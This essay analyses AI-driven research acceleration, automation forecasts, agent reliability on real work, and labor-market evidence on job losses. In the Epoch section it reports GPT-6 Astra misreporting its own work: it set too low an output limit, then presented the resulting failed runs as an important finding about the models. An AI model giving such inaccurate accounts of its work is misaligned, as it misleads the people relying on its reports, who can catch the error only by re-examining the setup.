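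Running the same calculation forward from Kwa's figure gives a much smaller effect. A 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and raise the overall pace by only about a third. Kwa's figure is for the spring and METR's is for the autumn, so part of the gap could be real growth. The rest of the gap implies that either AI now helps a great deal with work other than coding, or something other than AI caused more of Anthropic's speedup than METR thinks.

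### Experiments need chips

An AI system can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to run. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Each extra experiment needs chips, so if chips are scarce, setting up experiments faster will mostly leave more of them waiting to run.

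Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In the middle column of this table, compute stays fixed, and in the last column it triples, which is Kwa's figure for its current annual growth.

| Increase in researchers' output | Research speed with the same compute | Research speed with three times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
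| 3.5-fold | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 10-fold | 3.5 times | 5.8 times |
| 100-fold | 13 times | 21 times |

In this formula, more labor always speeds up research, but a hundredfold gain in labor makes it only 13 times as fast. If compute and labor are poorer substitutes than the formula assumes, research speed would instead approach a ceiling set by the number of chips. Progress would then depend on how quickly companies can buy more chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, research labor would have to grow six- to sevenfold a year to offset a drop in compute growth from fourfold to twofold. A tenfold gain from AI would be enough for one year, but a similar gain would be needed every year.

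AI researchers' own use of AI also takes compute. dprkay reads a chart from OpenAI as showing that the top tenth of its researchers by AI use each used at least $7,500 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's true cost is a tenth of that, it can double only a few more times before becoming hard to afford.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the compute argument because METR saw internal data and forecasts that outsiders have not seen. But Anthropic redacted the details, and the conclusion extends only to November 2027, before most of the period in which slower growth in chips and spending could take effect.

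### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

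| Method | Forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
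| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. However, the six results agree partly because they share evidence. Most rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, and Davidson's model gives its date only if progress compounds.

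The February 2027 date is the least secure. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the rare runs that matched METR's estimate of that speedup. They kept the wrong runs if the estimate is too high, and if it is correct, their model was missing something important that they have not yet identified. The forecast also moves later when they add a second condition, that the speedup in May was only 1.2-fold.

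OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a slightly later date, March 2028, as the target for an automated AI researcher. The company said in September that it had reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern", though in October its agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. But a proof is far easier to check than a choice of research direction, so AI research may not follow mathematics as quickly as Patel expects.

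The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait but doesn't rule out extreme change by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid compounding of AI progress, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

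Lifland and colleagues say METR's report is the biggest reason for their new dates. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, still put the odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The change in dates depends heavily on how much AI has sped up progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. If the true figure is 1.3, as METR's estimate for all developers would imply, it falls within that range, and there is much less reason to move the forecasts to 2027.

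## From test scores to paid work

Forecasts of automated research mostly extend trends in test scores or in what staff say about their own productivity. An employer considering an agent for a task needs to know how often it finishes that kind of task correctly without help. The best-known time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from an employee.

### How higher standards shorten the horizon

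Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If h is its 50 percent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

P = 2^(−t/h)

The longest task it can complete with a success rate s is then:

t = h × ln(1/s) / ln 2

The horizon at an 80 percent success rate is about a third of the 50 percent horizon (a multiplier of 0.32). At 99 percent, the horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon (0.0145).

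GPT-5, the 2025 model, had a shorter 80 percent horizon than this rule predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for the model as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. The rule predicts 44 minutes for the second figure, while METR's usual logistic curve, with its slope of 0.86, predicts 27 minutes. The two curves differ more as the required success rate rises, as the table shows for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours.

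| Success rate required | Longest task, constant risk of failure | Longest task, METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80 percent | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90 percent | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 99 percent | 35 minutes | 11 minutes |

The constant-risk rule fails because mistakes cluster in certain tasks. Even among tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third. An employer who knew in advance which tasks those were could automate them completely despite the poor average success rate, but would otherwise have to check everything.

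The 99 percent row is a guess under either curve. METR's January suite had 228 tasks, so two faulty ones would give a perfect model a failure rate of about 1 percent. The logistic curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on those 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon falls in the flat range, where a small change in success rate moves the horizon a long way.

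Even a rough version of the calculation shows how much the pace of progress matters for automation. If the logistic curve keeps its shape, the horizons for all success rates double at the same pace, and models meet stricter standards later. Starting from a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, models would complete week-long tasks with 80 percent success by summer 2027 if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and by spring 2028 if they doubled every seven. They would reach 99 percent success in early 2029 at the faster pace and in spring 2031 at the slower one. The slowdown would therefore delay 80 percent success by about eight months and 99 percent success by more than two years.

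### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The best recent data on real work come from inside OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks from researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

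Coding agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. Monitoring mostly means watching for known signs of trouble. The low rate for writing code is more surprising, because coding is supposed to be what agents do best.

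Two success rates per month are enough to fit the kind of curve METR uses. The calculation below places each range of tasks at the geometric mean of its endpoints, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13 percent | 35 percent |
| Fitted 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
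| Fitted 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this fit, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but far from a plateau. The 80 percent horizon barely moved. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but not much more reliable on short ones. The last row is the least certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks it was fitted to.

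Researchers' choices about what to delegate could distort these figures in either direction. People who learn which tasks agents do well will give them more of those tasks. If a team's delegated work consisted only of monitoring at 79 percent and serving code at 25 percent, raising the share of monitoring from 20 to 60 percent would lift average success from 36 to 57 percent with no improvement in the agents. But people who come to trust agents also give them harder work, which lowers the average. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about delegation could explain part of the gain. The time ranges are also estimates of human effort, since nobody timed a person doing the same work.

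OpenAI's researchers find agents useful despite all these failures. On an average day in October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, 11 times as much as before. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, though, and running time measures activity rather than results. Interviewees complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

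The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used as much as $23,000. Dividing the median by 5.7 workdays of running time gives roughly $50 an hour. An agent may do several hours of human work in one hour, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than list prices. But $50 an hour is cheap only compared with an AI researcher's pay. A firm replacing a clerk would have to check much more carefully how many of those hours produced usable work.

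Anthropic's figures look more impressive, but they measure the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. By the company's own index, that share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so a task can count even if a person finished it. The index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

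### Do the trend charts overstate real work?

Naam uses data from OpenAI and similar data from Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what agents can do at work. He converts a model's ECI score to an equivalent METR horizon at 80 percent success, then divides that by the company's internal horizon. The converted horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

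Another of Naam's comparisons puts the best models' projected horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The rough fit above gave 16 minutes for OpenAI, so the low figure doesn't depend on one person's method.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts would predict. The fit supports slower growth at 80 percent but much less at 50 percent. Someone who judges progress by what agents can sometimes do will therefore see rapid growth, while someone who needs dependable work will see very little in the same data.

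Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. Using it does add error, since the 33-fold ratio involves no horizon measured by METR. But METR's own November reading gives a similar ratio. A 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours implies an 80 percent horizon of about eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Data from these two companies would be a poor guide to the best agents if Anthropic were far ahead of both, but public models don't show such a lead. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference would require a lead of 18 months, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were within two points of each other on the ECI. Anthropic could have a larger lead in unreleased models, but it has published less detail than OpenAI about the everyday work such models do.

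The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, or leave out information the agent needs, whereas benchmark builders remove such tasks. Suppose 15 percent of delegated tasks are impossible. The agent must then succeed at 94 percent of the possible ones to reach 80 percent overall, which on METR's curve cuts the 80 percent horizon to a fifth. If 20 percent are impossible, the agent must succeed at every possible task to reach 80 percent. Impossible tasks would also explain why OpenAI's 80 percent horizon barely grew while its 50 percent horizon more than doubled.

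Much of the remaining gap could arise because METR and OpenAI count different people's hours. METR counts the hours of people new to the work, and its own staff were 5 to 18 times faster on code they maintained. OpenAI presumably bases its estimates on its own researchers, who know their systems well. A 40-hour task on METR's scale might then be a two-to-eight-hour task on OpenAI's, a difference close to that between the two 50 percent horizons. Together with a moderate share of impossible tasks, this could account for the whole 33-fold ratio.

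If so, the charts measure what they were designed to measure, but many readers misunderstand the unit. The correction still matters for jobs, because employers pay experienced staff who know the firm's systems and who receive vague or incomplete requests. For those employers, OpenAI's 12 minutes is a better guide to what an agent can do unsupervised than METR's eight hours. But the correction does not imply a plateau. Dividing every horizon by 33 delays each milestone by five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace.

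### Work that needs judgment

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work, using the standards it applies to staff. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job, and AI failed every task. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October, covering five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Reviewers then scored the work against a rubric of requirements that a human employee would have to meet.

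Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low an output limit for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

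The first of these errors is more worrying for an employer because a false finding in a polished report can be caught only by someone who examines how the experiment was set up, whereas a cluttered chart is obvious at a glance. Agents generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required inferring a pattern from examples.

A score of 65 percent does not mean that AI is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, because the missing requirements may be the hardest. It also takes very high scores before complete successes become common. If a task has ten requirements and the agent has the same independent chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting all ten rises like this:

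| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65 percent | 1 percent |
| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent |

Real requirements are not independent, so the exact figures will differ, but the pattern is general. An employer might see almost no benefit as the average score climbs from 65 to 85 percent, then find that agents can do a large share of the work after a gain of only a few more points. A plateau at 97 percent would therefore affect jobs much more than one at 85 percent, even though the two would look similar on a chart of test scores.

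Epoch now partly automates the making of basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt. It has also dropped this task from its test. The average score therefore leaves out the task that AI does best, and if Epoch keeps removing tasks in this way, its scores will understate progress. In a later round, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard.

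METR has found similar weaknesses in research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time and more evidence from Anthropic to be confident.

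METR's November test is harder to interpret. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, also reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness, so that a sound but unremarkable design would pass even if METR's staff had no reason to adopt it. They could also refer to different models or different grading. In each case, models improved at a task that depends on judgment, though not enough to produce evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use.

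Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People have to grade the answers, so METR can collect far fewer results than it can for coding. If judgment stopped improving in 2027, it might take a year or more for anyone to notice.

### Benchmarks of paid work

Other groups have built tests from the work that firms and freelancers sell. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields and counts a project as automated only if the result would satisfy a client. According to a reader's comment on the post by Hong and colleagues, the best agent of GPT-5's generation automated 2.5 percent of projects, and GPT-5 automated 1.7 percent. Among the failures, 45.6 percent were below a professional standard and 35.7 percent were incomplete or had badly formed files.

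Those scores are too old to describe today's agents, because METR's horizon has grown from about two hours to 40 since GPT-5. The types of failure are more informative. An agent can find missing and broken files by opening its own work and checking it against a list, so longer reasoning and better tools should remove many of these faults. Poor quality is harder to fix, because the agent has to know what a demanding client would object to. Epoch's reviewers found the same weakness in much newer models.

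GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, aims to represent the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think this is the wrong aim. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, released its own test, GDPx, in November. Its 206 tasks come from 14 specialized suppliers and cover 11 fields where the firm expects frontier models to be most valuable, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

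Kan and colleagues object that choosing fields by their share of GDP gives too much weight to work where AI matters little. They argue that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2, and that even fewer will be worth the price of its successors. This reasoning makes sense for tracking the frontier or predicting what customers will pay for it, but it leaves out too much for estimating job losses. For example, GDPx deliberately excludes government and real estate, which employ many people in ordinary office work. A cheaper model that handled half of that work could displace more people than one that designs chips brilliantly, and GDPx would not capture it.

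Much office work consists of using software through a screen, a skill that OSWorld 2.0 tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on the test and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time per task fell by almost half, while the failure rate fell by only a fifth, from 34.3 to 27.4 percent. Retrying takes less time with a faster model, which helps when the software shows whether the attempt worked, but much less when a mistake looks like a correct result, as a wrong entry in a customer's record can.

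Some evidence suggests that progress extends beyond programming. In 2025, METR compared nine benchmarks covering science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found that horizons in these fields were generally growing about as fast as in software, where they doubled every seven months. The comparison predates the recent speedup, so it cannot show whether the other fields sped up too.

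### What it takes to hand over a whole task

An agent can save time well before an employer can let it work unsupervised. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes 45 minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the task from scratch. At a success rate of 46 percent, the person spends 2.4 hours on average, a saving of about a fifth. At 79 percent, the saving is more than half. At 25 percent, the rate at which OpenAI's agents succeed on serving code, the person saves no time.

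In all these cases a person still reads every result. Full automation means dropping that check, and whether that saves money depends on how much a missed error costs. Suppose the check takes 15 minutes and catches every error. The table shows the extra loss from a missed error, in hours of paid work, above which dropping the check costs more than it saves.

| Agent's success rate | Loss per missed error at which dropping the check breaks even |
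|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1.25 hours |
| 95 percent | 5 hours |
| 99 percent | 25 hours |
| 99.9 percent | 250 hours |

An agent that succeeds 80 or 95 percent of the time might be good enough for a first draft or a chart for an internal meeting. A payment to the wrong supplier or a fault in software that customers rely on could easily cause losses worth more than 25 hours of work, so an agent would need to succeed at these tasks more than 99 percent of the time. Employers will therefore automate low-stakes tasks first, even where agents are equally good at others. Firms can also lower the required success rate by limiting the damage from errors, for instance by keeping changes reversible or having software check the results.

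Checking can become the bottleneck. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Where computers cannot check results as they can in mathematics, ten times as much output means about ten times as much reading for experienced staff, unless they accept more errors.

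An agent also needs access and authority. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. The agent had done nearly all the work, but the engineer still had to understand the problem well enough to decide. The company could let the agent deploy its own fixes, and better test scores make that decision easier. But the company would still have to settle in advance which changes the agent may make and who is responsible for a bad one.

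Most jobs combine tasks at very different stages of automation. Someone at OpenAI who spent half the week monitoring training runs and half writing serving code could pass much of the monitoring to agents but almost none of the coding. The job would not disappear, but two people could perhaps do the work that remained for three. If capability stopped rising at that point, the firm would still have to decide whether to employ fewer people or get more done with the same number.

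## Adoption and the job losses seen so far

Most firms that use AI seem to be getting more done with the staff they have, or are not yet getting enough out of it to choose between doing more work and cutting staff. Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms and tasks, takes time because each firm has to buy the tool, get people to use it, redesign work around it and check what it produces. Once a firm has done this, the effect on jobs depends on whether customers buy more of the product when it gets cheaper. Tawil imagines a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Cheaper checkout doesn't lead shoppers to buy much more, so three jobs are lost. Software could turn out differently if companies want much more of it than they can now afford.

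### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target after ten months.

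The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though this may be partly because more productive people use AI more. By comparing each developer with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in all developers' output in early 2026, and the researchers cannot tell how much of that rise was due to AI.

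Reviewing the extra code became the bottleneck. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, and the company coped mainly by having software review code. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but would not reveal problems that build up slowly.

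The company did not use the gain to cut staff. If total pull requests rose 3.1-fold and pull requests per developer rose 2.1-fold, the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of the additional people were managers who had gone back to programming, so hiring accounts for only part of the increase. Conditions at the company were close to a best case for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and a lot of new code. AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories started since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. A bank with decades-old systems might therefore gain much less.

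### From more code to more software

A pull request is still several steps away from something a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI user with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows output after developers adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

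| Measure of output | Level after adoption (1 = no AI tools) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages where people still do the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, and giving the two inputs equal weight for illustration, that elasticity implies:

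output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code with the same human effort raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. To raise output much more, a firm needs AI that can also review, test and release the code, or more people to do that work.

Demand is a further limit. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and to a lesser extent on Google Play. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four marketplaces they checked. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. These figures exclude the software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which many programmers work on.

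A firm with a long list of features to build can use a 30 percent gain to release more of them with the same team, while a firm that needs no more releases than before could produce them with about a quarter fewer developers.

### How much people use AI at work

Many workers use AI, but for a small part of the week. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46 percent of US adults used language models at work by mid-2025. Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports results from a regular US survey. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed adults spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working time using generative AI, and it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working time. In a 40-hour week, the upper figures amount to about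 two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved.

Employers strongly influence whether workers use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in late 2024. Where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work and 7 percent used them daily. Where employers offered all three, 93 percent had used them and 28 percent did so daily. About 43 percent of the workplaces encouraged chatbot use.

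The time AI saves workers leads to job losses only if employers cut staff to match. If US employers had done so for every minute saved, they would have cut about one job in 45 by mid-2026. In Denmark, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. But such surveys don't cover work that agents do unsupervised, which may be where AI replaces the most labor.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

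The best-known evidence of job losses comes from the records of ADP, which handles payroll for one in six US workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*, 2026). In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could speed up, and compare people of the same age. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the three economists see no widespread displacement across the economy.

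The 19 percent is the fall in young employment in the exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Since November 2022, young employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some young people may have found work there instead. Firms also seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more, and base pay has changed little.

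The falls are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, and in work that relies on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. We would expect both patterns if AI were the cause. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes evidence that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

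Other weaknesses are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. The 2025 version still found a 16 percent relative decline when comparing workers within the same firms, which suggested that struggling employers were not the whole explanation. With improved data, this kind of estimate still shows a relative decline but depends more on how the economists set up the calculation. Meng and Chen also note that young workers in the same kinds of occupation fell behind similarly around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

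Government records give partial support. Meng and Chen report that Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found a 12.4 percent relative decline among 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries through mid-2025 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Young workers in exposed occupations have very probably fallen behind, but how much of that is due to AI remains uncertain.

### Did the firms that adopted AI cut jobs?

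Exposure measures only what AI could do in an occupation. If using AI is reducing employment, the reductions should be largest at the firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this by linking survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces to official records of jobs, hours and earnings. They compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers.

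By December 2024, adoption had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than workers without chatbots or encouragement, but the difference was already there before ChatGPT. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, often into better-paid work, but too few of them moved to change the average.

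Young people's share of jobs fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points from roughly 8 percent. The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The margin of error allows for an extra fall of at most a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. Since they are 43 percent of the total, their adoption could explain at most 0.14 points, or less than a quarter of the national decline.

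The main objection is what economists call the missing intercept. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can't reveal anything that affects both equally. If all employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, both groups would shrink by the same amount and the difference would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard answer that the exposed occupations' share of the country's hours and earnings stayed at 20 percent, and that nearly all non-users report no effect on their pay. Neither fact rules out a freeze that affected only juniors, because they are a small part of the workforce.

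The data also stop at the end of 2024, when most people used chatbots and few used agents. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, gives more recent results for France. Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, while fewer contracts are ending. Total employment at firms that report intensive AI use does not differ significantly from that at other firms. As in Denmark, young people have fared worse, but with no visible loss of jobs at the firms using AI most.

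### What US household surveys show

Payroll data cover only one company's clients, whereas a household survey can cover the whole country. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes an analysis with the Budget Lab at Yale of how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of people in the most threatened occupations was broadly stable, when it should have dropped if AI were automating jobs at scale. The US research group EIG (2025) got similar results with each of five measures of exposure, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect.

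The newest results cover June to August 2026. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to study recent graduates, whom they chose as the group most vulnerable to AI. The graduates' unemployment rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate also shows no significant increase.

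These surveys include too few people to show much about narrow groups, such as 22- to 25-year-olds in one fifth of occupations. Unemployment figures can also miss graduates who settle for worse jobs. That could reconcile Fairlie and Wu's result with the payroll data, in which employment of young workers has grown in less exposed occupations.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers that gives another rough check on job losses. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent reported a promotion that they linked to AI. With a sample that size, the 3 percent could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 percent, and employees often don't know why they were let go. The survey also misses jobs that employers never advertised.

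### Pay

Employers could also respond to AI by changing wages, but the evidence is inconsistent. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) finds that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the asset manager Apollo, finds a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline is largest among the lowest earners and absent among the highest. Low-wage pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so part of the decline could be a return to normal. Neither result is strong enough to establish a trend, given the Danish finding of no effect and the flat base pay in the ADP data.

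### What a finding of no effect can exclude

Researchers report "no clear effect" when the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of results compatible with their data, includes zero, but that range may also include substantial job losses. Meng and Chen therefore ask whether the US data can rule out one outcome, in which employers used all the time AI saved to reduce employment.

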